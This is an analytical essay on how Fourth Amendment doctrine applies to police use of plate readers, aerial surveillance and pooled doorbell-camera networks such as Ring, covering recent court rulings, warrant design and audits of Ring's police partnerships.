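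The city argued that the planes could not track anyone for long, because they did not fly at night and their images showed people only as unidentified dots. The full Fourth Circuit rejected the argument, eight to seven. People usually start and end the day at the same house, so analysts could often work out who a dot was and resume tracking that person the next morning. Analysts could also check the dots against ground cameras and plate readers. The majority held that using the images was probably a search because the images let police deduce facts from the whole of people's movements.

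This decision answers two common defences of street cameras. The planes recorded only outdoor places, so a system doesn't have to follow people indoors to come within *Carpenter*. Their recordings also had gaps of half a day, so the record doesn't have to be continuous. But the narrow vote shows how contested both points are, and only federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas have to follow the decision. Doorbell cameras also cover a city much less completely than an aerial camera that records nearly all of it at once.

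### Plate readers before Chatrie

The Massachusetts court that decided *Mora* ruled on plate readers the same year, in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). Police had used cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to follow the trips of a man they suspected of dealing heroin, and had records of 48 crossings over about three months. The court held that this was not a search because four cameras at two fixed points revealed too little. It said that using enough cameras in enough places would be a search, but declined to give a number.

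Such a test protects people from a large future network but allows each small step towards it. It also leaves police unsure which additional camera will make their searches unlawful. Noffsinger argues in *The New McCarthyism* that the court was wrong about both plate readers and the mosaic theory.

Norfolk's network is much larger. The city has 176 Flock cameras and keeps their records for 21 days. At the rate they photographed Lee Schmidt's car, the database would hold about 73 records of it at any one time. On 27 January 2026, a federal judge in Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, mainly because of the gaps between the clusters of cameras. Parsi disputes the ruling in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, written for the campaign group Secure Justice.

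The judge had to follow the Baltimore decision, so the ruling depends on treating the two systems as different in kind. The planes could follow a dot along an entire journey, whereas a plate reader records a car only at isolated points. But the plate reader identifies the car at each point, which the planes never did. A continuous track of an unidentified dot may not reveal more than 73 separate records of an identified car.

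The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) noted in July that the appeals court would have guidance from *Chatrie* that the trial judge lacked. The court does not appear to have decided the case by early December 2026.

### Plate readers since Chatrie

Trial judges have begun to apply *Chatrie* to plate readers and disagree about what it requires. Orin Kerr's Reason post *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) describes the first such ruling he knew of, *United States v. Riley*, from California in September. Police investigating two kidnappings searched the Flock cameras of two cities and got four photographs from each search. The court held that this was not a Fourth Amendment search because the photographs could not produce a complete log of the defendant's movements or reveal anything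 about his family, politics or religion.

Part of that reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court refused to make the answer depend on how much information police obtain. The *Riley* court's better argument is that a plate database covers only the places with cameras, while a phone's location record covers nearly everywhere its owner goes. If the rule in *Chatrie* applies only to nearly complete databases, it doesn't apply to four photographs from an incomplete one.

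On 1 October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Kyle*. A Tulsa County deputy had looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's database with no ground for suspicion except its California plate. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), the deputy typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons, although he had seen no violation and had no evidence to investigate. The search returned a month of records, with more than 50 sightings in several states.

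Hill ruled that the deputy needed a warrant and excluded the evidence from the drug case. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that she described Flock searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". The phrase echoes *Knotts*, in which the Court put off the question of dragnets until one existed. Other judges don't have to follow Hill's decision. A Flock spokesman said it went against the weight of authority, including other recent rulings in Oklahoma, and that the company expected a higher court to overturn it.

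Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive in November. Sanders (2026) quotes both judges in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. Hill had warned that plate readers could come to resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". Lewis replied that a court must rule on the current facts, not guess what Flock might be able to do later. In his view, the database offered only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road, and only if the driver happened to pass a camera.

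Lewis's refusal to look ahead is open to question, because the *Carpenter* majority said that courts must take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. Courts still can't speculate about any possible future, but the nationwide network that Hill described already existed when the deputy searched it.

Case outcomes don't track the number of records police obtained. An opinion from the Northern District of Ohio, excerpted in *N.D.Ohio: ALPR does not equate with CSLI*, compares how much police obtained in earlier cases, including *Brown* and *Bowers*, discussed below.

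| Case | Sightings | Period | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Riley* (2026) | Four from each of two cities | Two investigations | No |
| *Brown* (2021) | About 24 | 10 weeks | No |
| *McCarthy* (2020) | 48 | About 3 months | No |
| *Kyle* (2026) | More than 50 | 1 month | Yes |
| *Bowers* (2021) | 106 | 4.5 months | No |
| *Schmidt* (2026) | 475 | 4.5 months | No |

Norfolk's cameras photographed Schmidt's car about twice as often per day as Flock's cameras photographed Kyle's. Kyle's case differed in the geographical spread of the sightings, the deputy's lack of any reason to look, and its date after *Chatrie*. A lack of suspicion can make a search unreasonable, but it doesn't explain why looking was a search at all, so the ruling has to depend on the scale of the network. The Ohio court admitted the evidence before it but warned that the technology had made a "qualitative leap". *United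 States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, calls a warrantless plate search in a robbery case a "close and difficult constitutional question".

Commentators disagree about the trend. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, concludes that recent federal and state cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. Reason regards *Kyle* as the exception and considers a California decision from the following day more typical. In that case, the judge dismissed a claim that San Jose's plate readers violate the state constitution. Reason is right that rulings like the San Jose one outnumber rulings like *Kyle* so far. But most rulings to date came before *Chatrie*, and appeals courts have not yet said how much of their reasoning still holds. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard argument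 on the question in July, and the Fifth Circuit did so in October.

### One long view or many short ones

The court in *Green* compared a person's daily life to the surface of the ocean. A phone or GPS tracker is like a buoy that drifts across the water and records whatever it meets. A pole camera is like an anchored instrument, which may record everything about the reef below it but little about the rest of the sea.

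A camera aimed at a house for months shows when its occupants sleep, who visits them and how often the house is empty, but not where they go after they leave the frame. A license plate reader network records a driver for only a second at each of many places, so it shows little about any one place but can link those sightings.

A single doorbell camera is fixed and has a narrow view, much like the camera in *Green*. Once a shared system can search many of them together, they provide short views of many places, and the closest precedents are the plate reader cases and the Baltimore planes case. The comparison with plate readers is imperfect because links between clips of a pedestrian are less reliable than matches between plate readings. Correct links reveal more, though, because a clip may show a companion, a placard or a pushchair.

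A doorbell network can also record one place for a long time. The camera across the street from a woman's house may record her front door every day, and Ring keeps a subscriber's clips for 180 days by default. That is longer than the recording in *Tafoya* and about as long as the longer one in *Mora*. Most doorbells record only when something moves, but police would learn little from footage of an empty street. An officer with access to the whole network could use the camera opposite to learn who the woman is and when she leaves home, then look for her on the other cameras. Courts have mostly considered long recording of one place and tracking across many places in separate cases, although the Baltimore majority came close to joining them when it used people's homes to connect one day's track with the next.

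One of the court's reasons in *Tuggle* was that agents had to choose the house in advance. That reason doesn't apply to a pooled network, because its recordings already exist when police choose whom to look for, as the phone records did in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

### Does search software change the constitutional question?

Andrew Ferguson argues in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025) that the theory does reach cameras that see only public places. Video analytics is software that identifies people and objects in video so that police can search for them. Ferguson writes about its use in real-time crime centres, police control rooms that combine video, plate readers and gunshot detectors. Chicago has linked more than 32,000 cameras in this way. The same software can run on video from private homes and businesses.

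The argument has two stages, and the first makes a smaller claim than the second:

1. The older cases that deny people privacy in public concerned human observation, sometimes with the help of a simple device. Video analytics sorts everything in view into categories and lets police find, for example, every man with an umbrella and trace one of them back across the cameras. The older cases therefore don't settle whether this is a search.
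2. *Jones* and *Carpenter* show that the Supreme Court objects to long-term digital tracking through systems of mass surveillance. Citywide video analytics is such a system, so its current use by police is a search.

Ferguson finds the first stage convincing but limited, because it shows only that the question is open. The court in *Green* expressly left AI and camera networks for another case, which supports his view.

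Part of the technical account is less convincing. Ferguson argues that the most important point for the Fourth Amendment is that the software is always searching, because it compares each new image with a store of labelled pictures to recognize, say, a bicycle. Current models process video using numerical settings learned in training, without consulting the training pictures, and labelling a bicycle reveals nothing that the camera's owner could not see. The comparison that matters for privacy happens when an officer enters a query and the software scores the stored embeddings of everyone who passed a camera. Ferguson's argument would be stronger if it rested on that step, and closer to the reasoning in *Chatrie*, decided a year after he wrote.

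Opponents first argue that software adds no observations. If police may lawfully watch each of 200 clips, they may also put them in order, and a computer that sorts them faster reveals nothing a patient detective could not have found. In a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Kerr remarks that connecting information used to count as good police work. If joining recordings were a search, a detective who watched one shop's video and then its neighbor's might need a warrant for the second.

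Taken alone, this argument is too broad, because it would also excuse the four weeks of GPS tracking that troubled five justices in *Jones*. Speed and cost have mattered to the Court because they change what police can do to large numbers of people. Someone who opposes Ferguson therefore needs a reason why cameras differ from trackers. The best one is that a tracker goes wherever the target goes, while a fixed camera records people only when they pass it, so cameras capture a person's movements only occasionally and with many gaps.

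Another problem is deciding when the use of public cameras becomes a search. Kerr thinks the only coherent rules for plate readers on public roads are that using them is always a search or that it never is. A rule based on the number of cameras would encourage a town to stay just below the limit, and a rule based on combining data would require courts to decide which combinations count. He expects judges to divide sharply between always and never, although most people would probably prefer something in between. Ferguson's focus on citywide systems gives a clear answer for Chicago but not for a town where police can search 40 doorbell cameras. Ferguson also thinks it would be better if lawmakers settled the matter, which they could do with exact numbers.

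### Three searches of a doorbell network

Both arguments are easier to judge against particular searches. In the examples below, an officer has direct access to a shared system and no warrant. The examples don't cover what difference private ownership of the cameras makes.

An officer investigating a burglary opens the clip that a doorbell camera on the house opposite recorded at 9:14 p.m., which shows a man walking past. *Carpenter* did not call conventional security cameras like this one into question, and under the opposing argument there is no Fourth Amendment search. Ferguson's argument leads to the same result, since the officer already knew where and when to look and used no software to find anyone.

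The answer is less certain if the officer typed "man in a red jacket" and the software went through a month of video from the whole city to return the same clip. The man has lost no more privacy than before, because the officer still sees him for a few seconds. But the query compared him with everyone else in the archive, and *Chatrie* gives some support for judging a search by the database police can access. Most courts would probably still find no search, as the court in *Riley* did with a handful of photographs.

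Suppose police search the video from 200 doorbell cameras for one person who walked past them all in an hour. The person would have covered about five kilometres, passing a camera every 25 metres, or every 18 seconds, on average. Even if only 30 percent of the cameras got a usable picture, police would have 60 sightings, twice as many as Google's Location History would have recorded in that hour. Software can recognise the same person on different cameras fairly well in this case, because the person is wearing the same clothes throughout.

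This is the hardest of the three cases. The opposing argument is strongest on duration, since an officer could have tailed the person for an hour without a search. The doorbells also don't record anyone indoors. But police can pick the hour afterwards, and the trail is dense enough that the usual defence about gaps fails. It may also show which door the person went through. Under the Baltimore decision, the defendant would have a good argument that this was a search. In a court that follows *Riley*, the government could reply that one dense hour along one route doesn't make the database all-encompassing.

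Suppose police search for the same person across a month of video. If the person passes 40 doorbells a day and 30 percent of them get a usable picture, the video would contain about 360 sightings, about seven times the 50 in *Kyle*. They could show where the person works, worships and spends the night. Ferguson's argument applies fully, since the month is about as long as the tracking in *Jones* and police could choose the target after the video was recorded. Judges who accept Hill's reasoning would very likely require a warrant.

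The opposing argument now has to rely on what the network misses. Twelve sightings a day is about an eighth of the 101 daily location points in *Carpenter*, and the judge in *Schmidt* considered gaps like these decisive. The software would also miss many sightings and return many false matches. These errors are a weak reason to excuse the search from the warrant requirement. A record full of them gives police a less accurate picture of the target and also exposes other people's movements, and an exemption based on poor matching would no longer apply once the software improved.

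## Does it matter that the cameras are privately owned?

In most of the cases above, police or their contractors ran the cameras. If a household owns the camera, the government can also argue that a private person made the recording, that the owner agreed to hand it over, and that the people in it had already exposed themselves to public view. Each argument rests on an older doctrine. None requires the consent of the passer-by, who neither owns the camera nor chose to appear in its recordings.

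### Recordings made by private people

Under the private search doctrine, the Fourth Amendment does not restrain private people unless they act for the government. In the leading case, *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company dismissed J. C. McDowell, and its representatives then broke open his desk and safe and took private papers, which later reached federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court let the prosecutors keep the papers, even if they were stolen, because no federal official had taken part in the search. The owner of a doorbell camera who lawfully films the pavement is in a much stronger position than the company's representatives were.

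The doctrine does limit what police may do with the things private people bring them. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express workers opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. The agents could reopen the package without a warrant because doing so told them nothing new. They could also test the powder, since the test could show only whether it was cocaine. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), by contrast, the recipient of misdelivered films had read the boxes and held a film up to the light. FBI agents went further and ran the films through a projector, which was a search.

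The Fourth Circuit applied this limit to software in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). Google's software had matched 156 files in Nico Lowers's online storage to known images of child abuse. Google's staff looked at 31 of them, and a detective later opened at least three others without a warrant. The court held that opening those files was a search, because the software had produced only a string of characters for each file, while the detective saw the pictures. It still admitted the evidence against Lowers, which police had found months later, after several intervening events. Two other federal appeals courts agree that a software match doesn't let police open a file without a warrant, and two disagree.

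A shopkeeper who gives police a month of recordings has probably watched almost none of them, so an officer who searches them all goes far beyond any private search. But the limit that *Walter* and *Lowers* set on such searches protects the person with a privacy interest in the films or files. Here that person is the shopkeeper, who has agreed to the search.

### Who can consent, and who can object

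Under the consent exception, police don't need a warrant if someone with authority over a place or thing voluntarily lets them search it. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), a woman let officers search the bedroom she shared with a robbery suspect, and the Supreme Court held that her consent was valid against him. Defence lawyers at Ifrah Law explain that the exception also lets police view Ring footage if the doorbell's owner agrees. Morris (2021) argues in *Surveillance by Amazon* that courts should not apply the exception to Ring footage.

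The reasoning in *Matlock* applies poorly to a passer-by. People who share a room take the risk that one of them will let someone in, but a pedestrian shares nothing with the owner of a doorbell camera. This difference helps the pedestrian only if they had a right to object to the search, and Fourth Amendment rights are personal. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), police found a rifle and ammunition in a car, and the passengers could not object to the search because they claimed neither the car nor the items.

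*United States v. Payner* (1980) shows how far this rule goes. A private investigator working with tax agents took a banker's briefcase so that they could copy the papers inside, which incriminated one of the bank's customers. The customer could not keep the evidence out of court because the briefcase wasn't his. By the same logic, if police illegally took a recording from a neighbour's house, the man it showed probably couldn't exclude it unless he had his own privacy interest in the recording.

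The government can use the third-party doctrine to argue that a pedestrian has no reasonable expectation of privacy in video from a private camera. In his *Chatrie* brief, Kerr traces the doctrine to an 1878 decision that protected sealed letters in the post but not newspapers and pamphlets that anyone could inspect. A pedestrian's appearance is open to inspection in much the same way. But unlike the bank customer in *Miller*, who chose to deal with a bank, a pedestrian has no dealings with the camera's owner or the company that stores the video.

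The camera's owner probably keeps a constitutional right in the video, even though the doctrine seems to fit the owner better than the person filmed, since the owner does give the video to a company. In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit held that people can reasonably expect privacy in files they store online, even if the provider warns that it may scan them. The court compared them to hotel guests, who expect the cleaner to come in but not the police. Kerr also accepts that people ordinarily keep their rights in files they store in what he calls a virtual locker. Doorbell video in a personal account fits that description quite well, so the Fourth Amendment gives the owner fairly strong protection and the person filmed very little.

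### When a private party acts for the police

The private search doctrine stops applying when a private party becomes an "instrument or agent" of the government. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), police asked a murder suspect's wife about guns in the house, and she brought out four and told the officers they could take them. The Supreme Court looked at all the circumstances and decided that she had not acted as an agent of the police.

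*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) shows that the government can make a private party its agent without ordering it to act. Federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs after some incidents and allowed them to do so after others. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, encouraged them and wanted the results.

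Lower courts commonly ask whether the government knew of the private search and encouraged or accepted it, and whether the private party meant to help the police or had its own purposes. A household that films its porch to catch parcel thieves has its own purpose, even if it would be glad to help the police.

If the private party is acting as the government's agent, courts treat its act as the government's, but they must still decide whether that act is a Fourth Amendment search. If an officer could film a pavement without carrying out a search, a neighbour who films it for the officer has not carried out a search either.

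### Four ways to get doorbell video

The law is clearest when an owner volunteers a clip. *Burdeau* and *Coolidge* both indicate that police may accept it without a warrant. No reported decision appears to have excluded doorbell footage for violating the Fourth Amendment rights of the person filmed. Ring footage has other problems in court, according to a North Carolina prosecutor cited in *Smile, You're on Neighborhood Watch*. It can be too grainy to identify anyone, owners are often unwilling to testify that it is authentic, and it is hard to prove that nobody has edited it.

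An owner who volunteers one clip may lose control over the rest of their footage. Alfred Ng's report, quoted in *Who Can Access Private Home Security Footage*, describes how police investigating a neighbour asked a Ring owner named Michael Larkin for two hours of video. Larkin sent clips of a car that had passed more than 12 times. Police then asked for the whole day, and a week later Ring told Larkin that a warrant required it to hand over footage from more than 20 cameras. These included cameras inside Larkin's home, according to Slashdot's *The Privacy Loophole in Your Doorbell*. A judge had to approve the demand, which gave Larkin some protection, but he could no longer refuse.

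Suppose instead that police send a footage request to 50 owners. The owners now look more like police agents because police start the process. But the owners made the recordings earlier for their own reasons, and each may ignore the request. *Coolidge* is a close comparison because police asked the wife about the guns. Courts would very likely find no search, although this prediction rests on analogy, not on a ruling about mass requests. If 15 owners respond, a passer-by would have to argue that combining the 15 clips was a search, even though each clip was lawfully provided.

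The analysis changes if police ask an owner to keep filming a particular neighbour, because the owner would then be filming for the police. University of Richmond points out that if police use a doorbell camera, the person living opposite may be under police surveillance all day without knowing it. Courts should treat a doorbell used this way like a pole camera. Most federal appeals courts that have ruled on pole cameras have allowed them, so the neighbour might lose even after proving that the owner was a police agent.

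The argument that a company acts as a government agent is strongest when it searches its customers' cameras at police request, because police start the search and the company has little purpose apart from helping them. Gorsuch reasoned in *Chatrie* that the government conducts a search when it enlists a private party to do the searching, and that it did so when it compelled Google to "rummage through" Chatrie's data. An informal request puts less pressure on a company than an order, but *Skinner* suggests that encouragement can be enough.

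Such a search would also go through the owners' stored video. Under *Lowers*, a company's right to scan its customers' files for its own purposes doesn't give police the same access. Without a warrant or the owners' consent, the search could violate the rights of many owners at once. Under *Payner*, the man in the resulting clip still couldn't rely on their rights. The owners could sue, but only if they found out about the search, and they would have little reason to care about one that led to somebody else's arrest. No court appears to have decided such a case for home cameras. If a company searched entirely on its own initiative and reported what it found, the private search doctrine would probably apply.

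When officers search a hub that receives private feeds continuously, it doesn't matter whether the camera owners are government agents, because the police do the searching. The owners' consent gives police lawful access to the video but doesn't settle whether searching the combined video intrudes on the privacy of the people in it. Private companies owned the phone records in *Carpenter*, and a private contractor took the pictures over Baltimore, but the courts in both cases still considered what the police could learn. The answer for a hub therefore depends mostly on the unsettled law about plate readers and camera networks.

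Project NOLA falls between a hub and a company search, because its own staff search the video and pass the results to police. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, held that a non-profit clearing house for reports of child abuse images was a government entity, or at least a government agent, when it opened a suspect's email. Federal law gave that organisation duties and powers that Project NOLA lacks. But if police ask Project NOLA to find someone and its staff search to help them, Project NOLA seems to meet the usual test for being a government agent.

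### What *Chatrie* changes for the passer-by

*Chatrie* weakens the third-party doctrine in a way that helps passers-by. The Supreme Court held that people don't truly share their location with a company merely by doing ordinary things on a phone. Pedestrians have even less choice than Chatrie, who could have turned off Location History. They have no account, receive no prompt and can avoid the cameras only by taking another route, if there is one.

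The Court also gave extra weight to people's use of Location History as a personal journal. That reasoning is less helpful to a passer-by filmed by a neighbour's camera, who usually doesn't know that the clip exists and can't watch or delete it. Gorsuch's approach would help even less, since it protects a person's own property and the clip belongs to the neighbour. Alito adds in his dissent that nobody owns historical facts about their own movements. He argues that if Chatrie had written a private memoir about the robbery, police could still have asked his proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union.

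The passer-by's best reply is *Carpenter*, where the Court protected cell-phone location records even though phone companies created them for their own business and most customers never knew about them. In *Chatrie*, the Court said that Location History was "more the individual's own" and so raised even stronger privacy interests. A personal connection to the records therefore strengthens the case for protection but is not required. But a doorbell camera films the street, while a phone also goes indoors, and the passer-by still has to overcome that difference.

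The best argument for the police is that the owner of a doorbell camera is a witness. A neighbour who sees a man walk past is free to tell a detective, and the man has no right to prevent it. A camera records the same event more reliably. If police needed a warrant to accept the clip, the law would make it harder for a willing witness to share a video than to describe what they remember. This argument is persuasive for a single clip, and probably for 15 clips that owners chose to send.

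The best argument for the passer-by is that a pooled network can reveal their whole route, which no witness could. Each owner controls a view of a few metres of pavement and can agree to share that. None of them knows the whole route, so it is odd to say that any of them agreed to disclose it. The government can reply that detectives have always combined witness statements, but those detectives had to persuade each witness separately. The owners' consent is therefore a much weaker justification for a month-long search of a whole network than for the handover of one clip.

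### What would a warrant for pooled footage describe?

If courts require a warrant for such searches, police will have to show probable cause and describe what they want to search. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that the description typically covers the area and time period, and that it must take account of the technology. For a pooled network, police would have to name the cameras or mark their area on a map, set the hours, and describe the person or vehicle.

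After a burglary at 9:14 p.m., a warrant might let police search footage from every connected camera within 150 metres, recorded between 8:45 and 9:45 p.m., for a man with a red jacket and a grey backpack. Since the software ranks everyone by similarity to that description, the warrant should also set a minimum similarity score or a maximum number of results. Otherwise an officer could keep scrolling through people who match the description less and less.

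Searching video for a description closely resembles a geofence warrant, because the software has to check everyone in the records to find an unknown suspect. But a geofence tests only a phone's position, while matching a description requires a judgement about appearance. Police can also search for a description without naming any area. A warrant that allowed officers to examine all 18,000 sightings from the earlier month-long search for this description would be hard to defend as specific.

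Kerr argues that a geofence warrant can be valid without a named suspect. His main precedent is *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld a warrant that police had used to search a student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify protesters, even though the newspaper was not a suspect. Doorbell video is a close parallel, since the police in *Zurcher* also wanted an innocent third party's pictures to identify strangers. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, objects that geofence warrants never specify a user to identify. *Zurcher* is a fairly good answer to that objection, but it involved a single office, so it offers less support for searching thousands of accounts.

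Police would often want to follow a match from the first camera to others outside the area. This is like the second step in *Chatrie*, where Jackson objected that no judge had approved the officers' choices. Kerr doubts that the Fourth Amendment allows warrants with several stages, and would prefer police to collect everything within the area at once, with limits on how they use innocent people's data. For video, requiring officers to return to the judge with the matching clip before searching outside the area would protect privacy better. The delay would matter little in most searches of stored recordings, and an exception for emergencies could cover the rest.

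Probable cause also depends on the chance of finding useful evidence. Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's policy on geofence warrants, told Kerr that the warrants were not "much more than investigative lottery tickets". Kerr suggests that Chatrie could have used this to argue that the police lacked probable cause. A search of cameras near a crime scene may be much more likely to find useful evidence. Identifying everyone flagged in the earlier citywide search would be harder to justify, because fewer than one hit in five was right.

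### Has the software searched people it doesn't match?

Chatrie argued that a geofence warrant searches every user's account. Civil liberties groups called such searches "indiscriminate dragnets" in a brief quoted in Reason's *Controversial Geofence Warrants Face Supreme Court Challenge* (2026). If they are right, a query to a pooled camera network searches everyone in the archive, and it is hard to see how a warrant could justify that.

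Kerr (2026) argues in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* that the size of a search depends mainly on the filter's settings and on what they expose to human observation. His brief compares the people the filter rejects to the owner of a bag that a drug-sniffing dog passes without reacting. The computer finds no match, so nobody learns anything about them. Kerr adds that the amount of data scanned depends on how the network is designed. If Ring, for example, combined its households' embeddings into one index, an officer who ran the same query and got the same clips would learn no more about anyone.

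The comparison with a dog works less well for people the software does match. The Supreme Court treats a dog sniff as special because it reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a hypothetical algorithm that flags a farmer who has bought fertilizer and a truck and emailed an uncle in Lebanon. An agent then reads the farmer's bank and phone records and finds nothing wrong. Wearing a red jacket is also legal, so a video match can expose an innocent person's movements.

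Kerr's test can take account of this. The earlier citywide search would expose the innocent people in its 180 false matches, and a lower match threshold would expose more. The threshold would therefore affect how large the search was in law.

Sometimes the lack of a match is revealing too. Kerr's brief argues that police learn nothing of interest when they find out that a phone was somewhere on the planet outside a geofence. But if officers search the cameras around a mosque for one known man on a Friday and find nothing, they have some evidence that he stayed away. Kerr's article counts implicitly exposed information when deciding whether a search occurred, so it could treat the officers' query as a search of that man, though not of the other people whom the software rejected.

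This seems a better rule than treating everyone in the database as searched, because it depends on what officers learn and still allows narrow warrants. It fits less well with the Supreme Court's concern in *Chatrie* about how much of people's lives a database lets the government examine. The Court used that concern to explain why obtaining Chatrie's own records was a search, but did not decide whether police had also searched the millions of users outside the circle. The Fourth Circuit may have to decide that when it reviews the Midlothian warrant.

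## What have studies of doorbell-camera partnerships with police found?

Several arguments for letting police use doorbell video without a warrant depend on owners freely choosing to share it. Ring has repeatedly changed how police can request video since 2018, and most of the research describes arrangements that no longer exist. Researchers have measured what owners posted, which crimes police asked about and how many agencies signed up. They know much less about how many owners agreed to share video when asked, or what police did with it.

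### From private agreements to public requests

In December 2018, Ring signed an agreement with the police department in Lakeland, Florida. The agreement gave officers an online portal with a map of the active Ring doorbells in their town, according to *Circular Surveillance*. Many other departments made agreements with Ring. To get video, an officer chose an area and a time, and Ring emailed the owners there who had recordings from that period.

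*Ring Neighbors & NPSS* (Friedman, Heydari and colleagues, 2021), an audit by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, is the fullest account of this system. Ring asked for the audit in early 2020 and gave the auditors access to its internal documents, its staff and three full months of police requests. The Policing Project kept control of the text and gave its $25,000 fee to charity, but it had agreed not to publish information that Ring considered confidential.

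The early agreements were secretive. Ring told at least one department that the portal, the map and the sample request emails "should not be shared with the public". It also wrote or approved some of the statements departments issued. In a Verge story reposted by TechYes, Ring said it asked to see press releases before police sent them out. Calacci reports in *Corporate surveillance of the commons + Amazon Ring* that Ring also trained officers in how to get owners to share video.

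Ring also helped put the cameras on people's homes. It donated several hundred devices in Newark, New Jersey, in 2018, and it matched up to $100,000 of local governments' spending on subsidies. Some agencies reportedly gave subsidies only to residents who promised to hand over any footage that police requested, so those residents gave up their right to refuse before any crime took place. Another agency, in a program that didn't involve Ring, offered more money to homes with "optimal viewpoints" of the block.

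During the audit, Ring replaced the emails with public posts called Requests for Assistance. Each post had to include a case number and the type of incident, and could cover at most 12 hours and half a square mile. Police could use the same case number no more than twice. Ring published the text of every request on the agency's public profile. It also dropped the confidentiality terms, stopped actively recruiting police departments, and promised to keep immigration and other federal agencies off the service.

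Siminoff left Ring in 2023, according to WBUR (2025), and has since returned as chief executive. The company closed the request tool in early 2024, while he was away. A spokesperson would not say why, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon's Ring App Will No Longer Make It Easy for Cops*. Police could still knock on doors or serve a warrant.

A little over a year later, in April 2025, Ring announced a partnership with Axon that would let police ask owners for footage again, according to a critical report by EFF, a digital rights group. The new tool, Community Requests, requires an agency to work through an outside company's evidence system, according to Police1. Ring and Flock announced a plan in October 2025 for Flock to become another such company, but they cancelled it on 12 February 2026.

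Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) says cancelling the integration allows both companies to serve their customers best. Politicians gave a different explanation. Krishnamoorthi wrote that the cancellation followed "pushback", and *Markey Statement on End of Amazon Ring and Flock Partnership* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, pointed to the backlash against the Super Bowl commercial. The timing supports the politicians' explanation, though neither company has confirmed it. The cancellation did not affect requests through Axon.

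### How many agencies joined

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has obtained much of the public data from the company. The table below uses two of its replies to him, Amazon (2022) and Amazon (2025), and a count from *Accidental Spies* (2023), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom The Markup. The figures cover agencies that partner with Ring. These agencies get accounts on the Neighbors Public Safety Service, their version of Ring's message feed.

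| Date | Police agencies | Fire departments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Over 1,400 | – | Calacci |
| December 2021 | About 2,000 | Nearly 400 | Friedman and colleagues |
| July 2022 | 2,161 | 455 | Amazon |
| September 2023 | 2,604 | 589 | The Markup |
| November 2025 | 2,723 | 626 | Amazon |

Growth was fastest early on. Only 62 agencies joined in 2018, but 696 joined in 2019 and 913 in 2020. *Senator Markey's Probe into Amazon Ring Reveals New Privacy Problems*, published by the senator's office, describes the July 2022 total as more than five times the number in November 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, because its yearly figures add up to 758 agencies by the end of 2019, which implies that the July 2022 total was a little under three times as large.

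After the audit, Ring said it would recruit agencies that could respond to problems without police. By November 2025 the service included 27 agencies that deal with homelessness, addiction, mental health and related needs, about one for every hundred police departments. It included no public health agencies.

These counts include any department with an account, whether it sent hundreds of requests or never asked for a clip. Since 2024 they have been even less informative about footage, because requests now run through Axon, and Amazon's 2025 letter does not give the number of agencies that use Community Requests.

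### How many requests police sent, and how many owners answered

In roughly the first eleven months of 2021, police sent more than 20,000 requests through Ring and downloaded less than 100 hours of the video that owners shared in return. Friedman and colleagues estimate that this amounts to fewer than 8,000 clips, at 45 seconds per clip, or fewer than one clip for every two requests.

The audit's published figures do not show how often owners responded to police requests. Owners shared many more clips than police downloaded, but Ring would not let the auditors publish the number shared. Police could not calculate the response rate either, because Ring did not tell them how many owners had seen a request. After requests became public posts, the total number of videos shared fell. Police also downloaded fewer videos, but a larger share of those they received. The audit does not explain the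 fall. Owners may have found a post easier to ignore than an email, or the stricter rules may have screened out vague requests.

Ring has released figures on only one case involving Community Requests. After the Brown University shooting in December 2025, seven neighbours shared 168 videos within hours, according to Ring (2026). They shared an average of 24 each, so a few willing owners can supply many videos. Ring chose the case as a success story and did not say how many households received the request, so the case doesn't show how willing owners usually are.

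The audit has better data on the reasons for requests. Thefts from vehicles accounted for 25 percent of requests, shootings for 16 percent, thefts from homes for 11 percent and vandalism for 4 percent. In another 15 percent, the auditors could not tell what crime police were investigating, and a few requests mentioned no incident and just asked for footage of suspicious activity. Ring later began to reject requests that were too vague.

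Amazon cited these results to Markey as evidence that most requests concerned relatively serious crimes, and added that the audit "did not establish" that requests lead to over-policing of minor offences. The auditors had no way to establish this, because Ring does not know how often a clip leads to an arrest or for what offence, and they knew of no police agency that published such data.

The auditors also looked for signs that requests put pressure on owners and found none. They suspected that an electronic message is less intimidating than an officer at the door. This seems plausible, but the evidence they describe came from Ring's staff, documents and request records. Owners would be better placed to say whether they felt free to refuse. The auditors cite a police captain who said that officers knock on doors when owners don't answer electronic requests.

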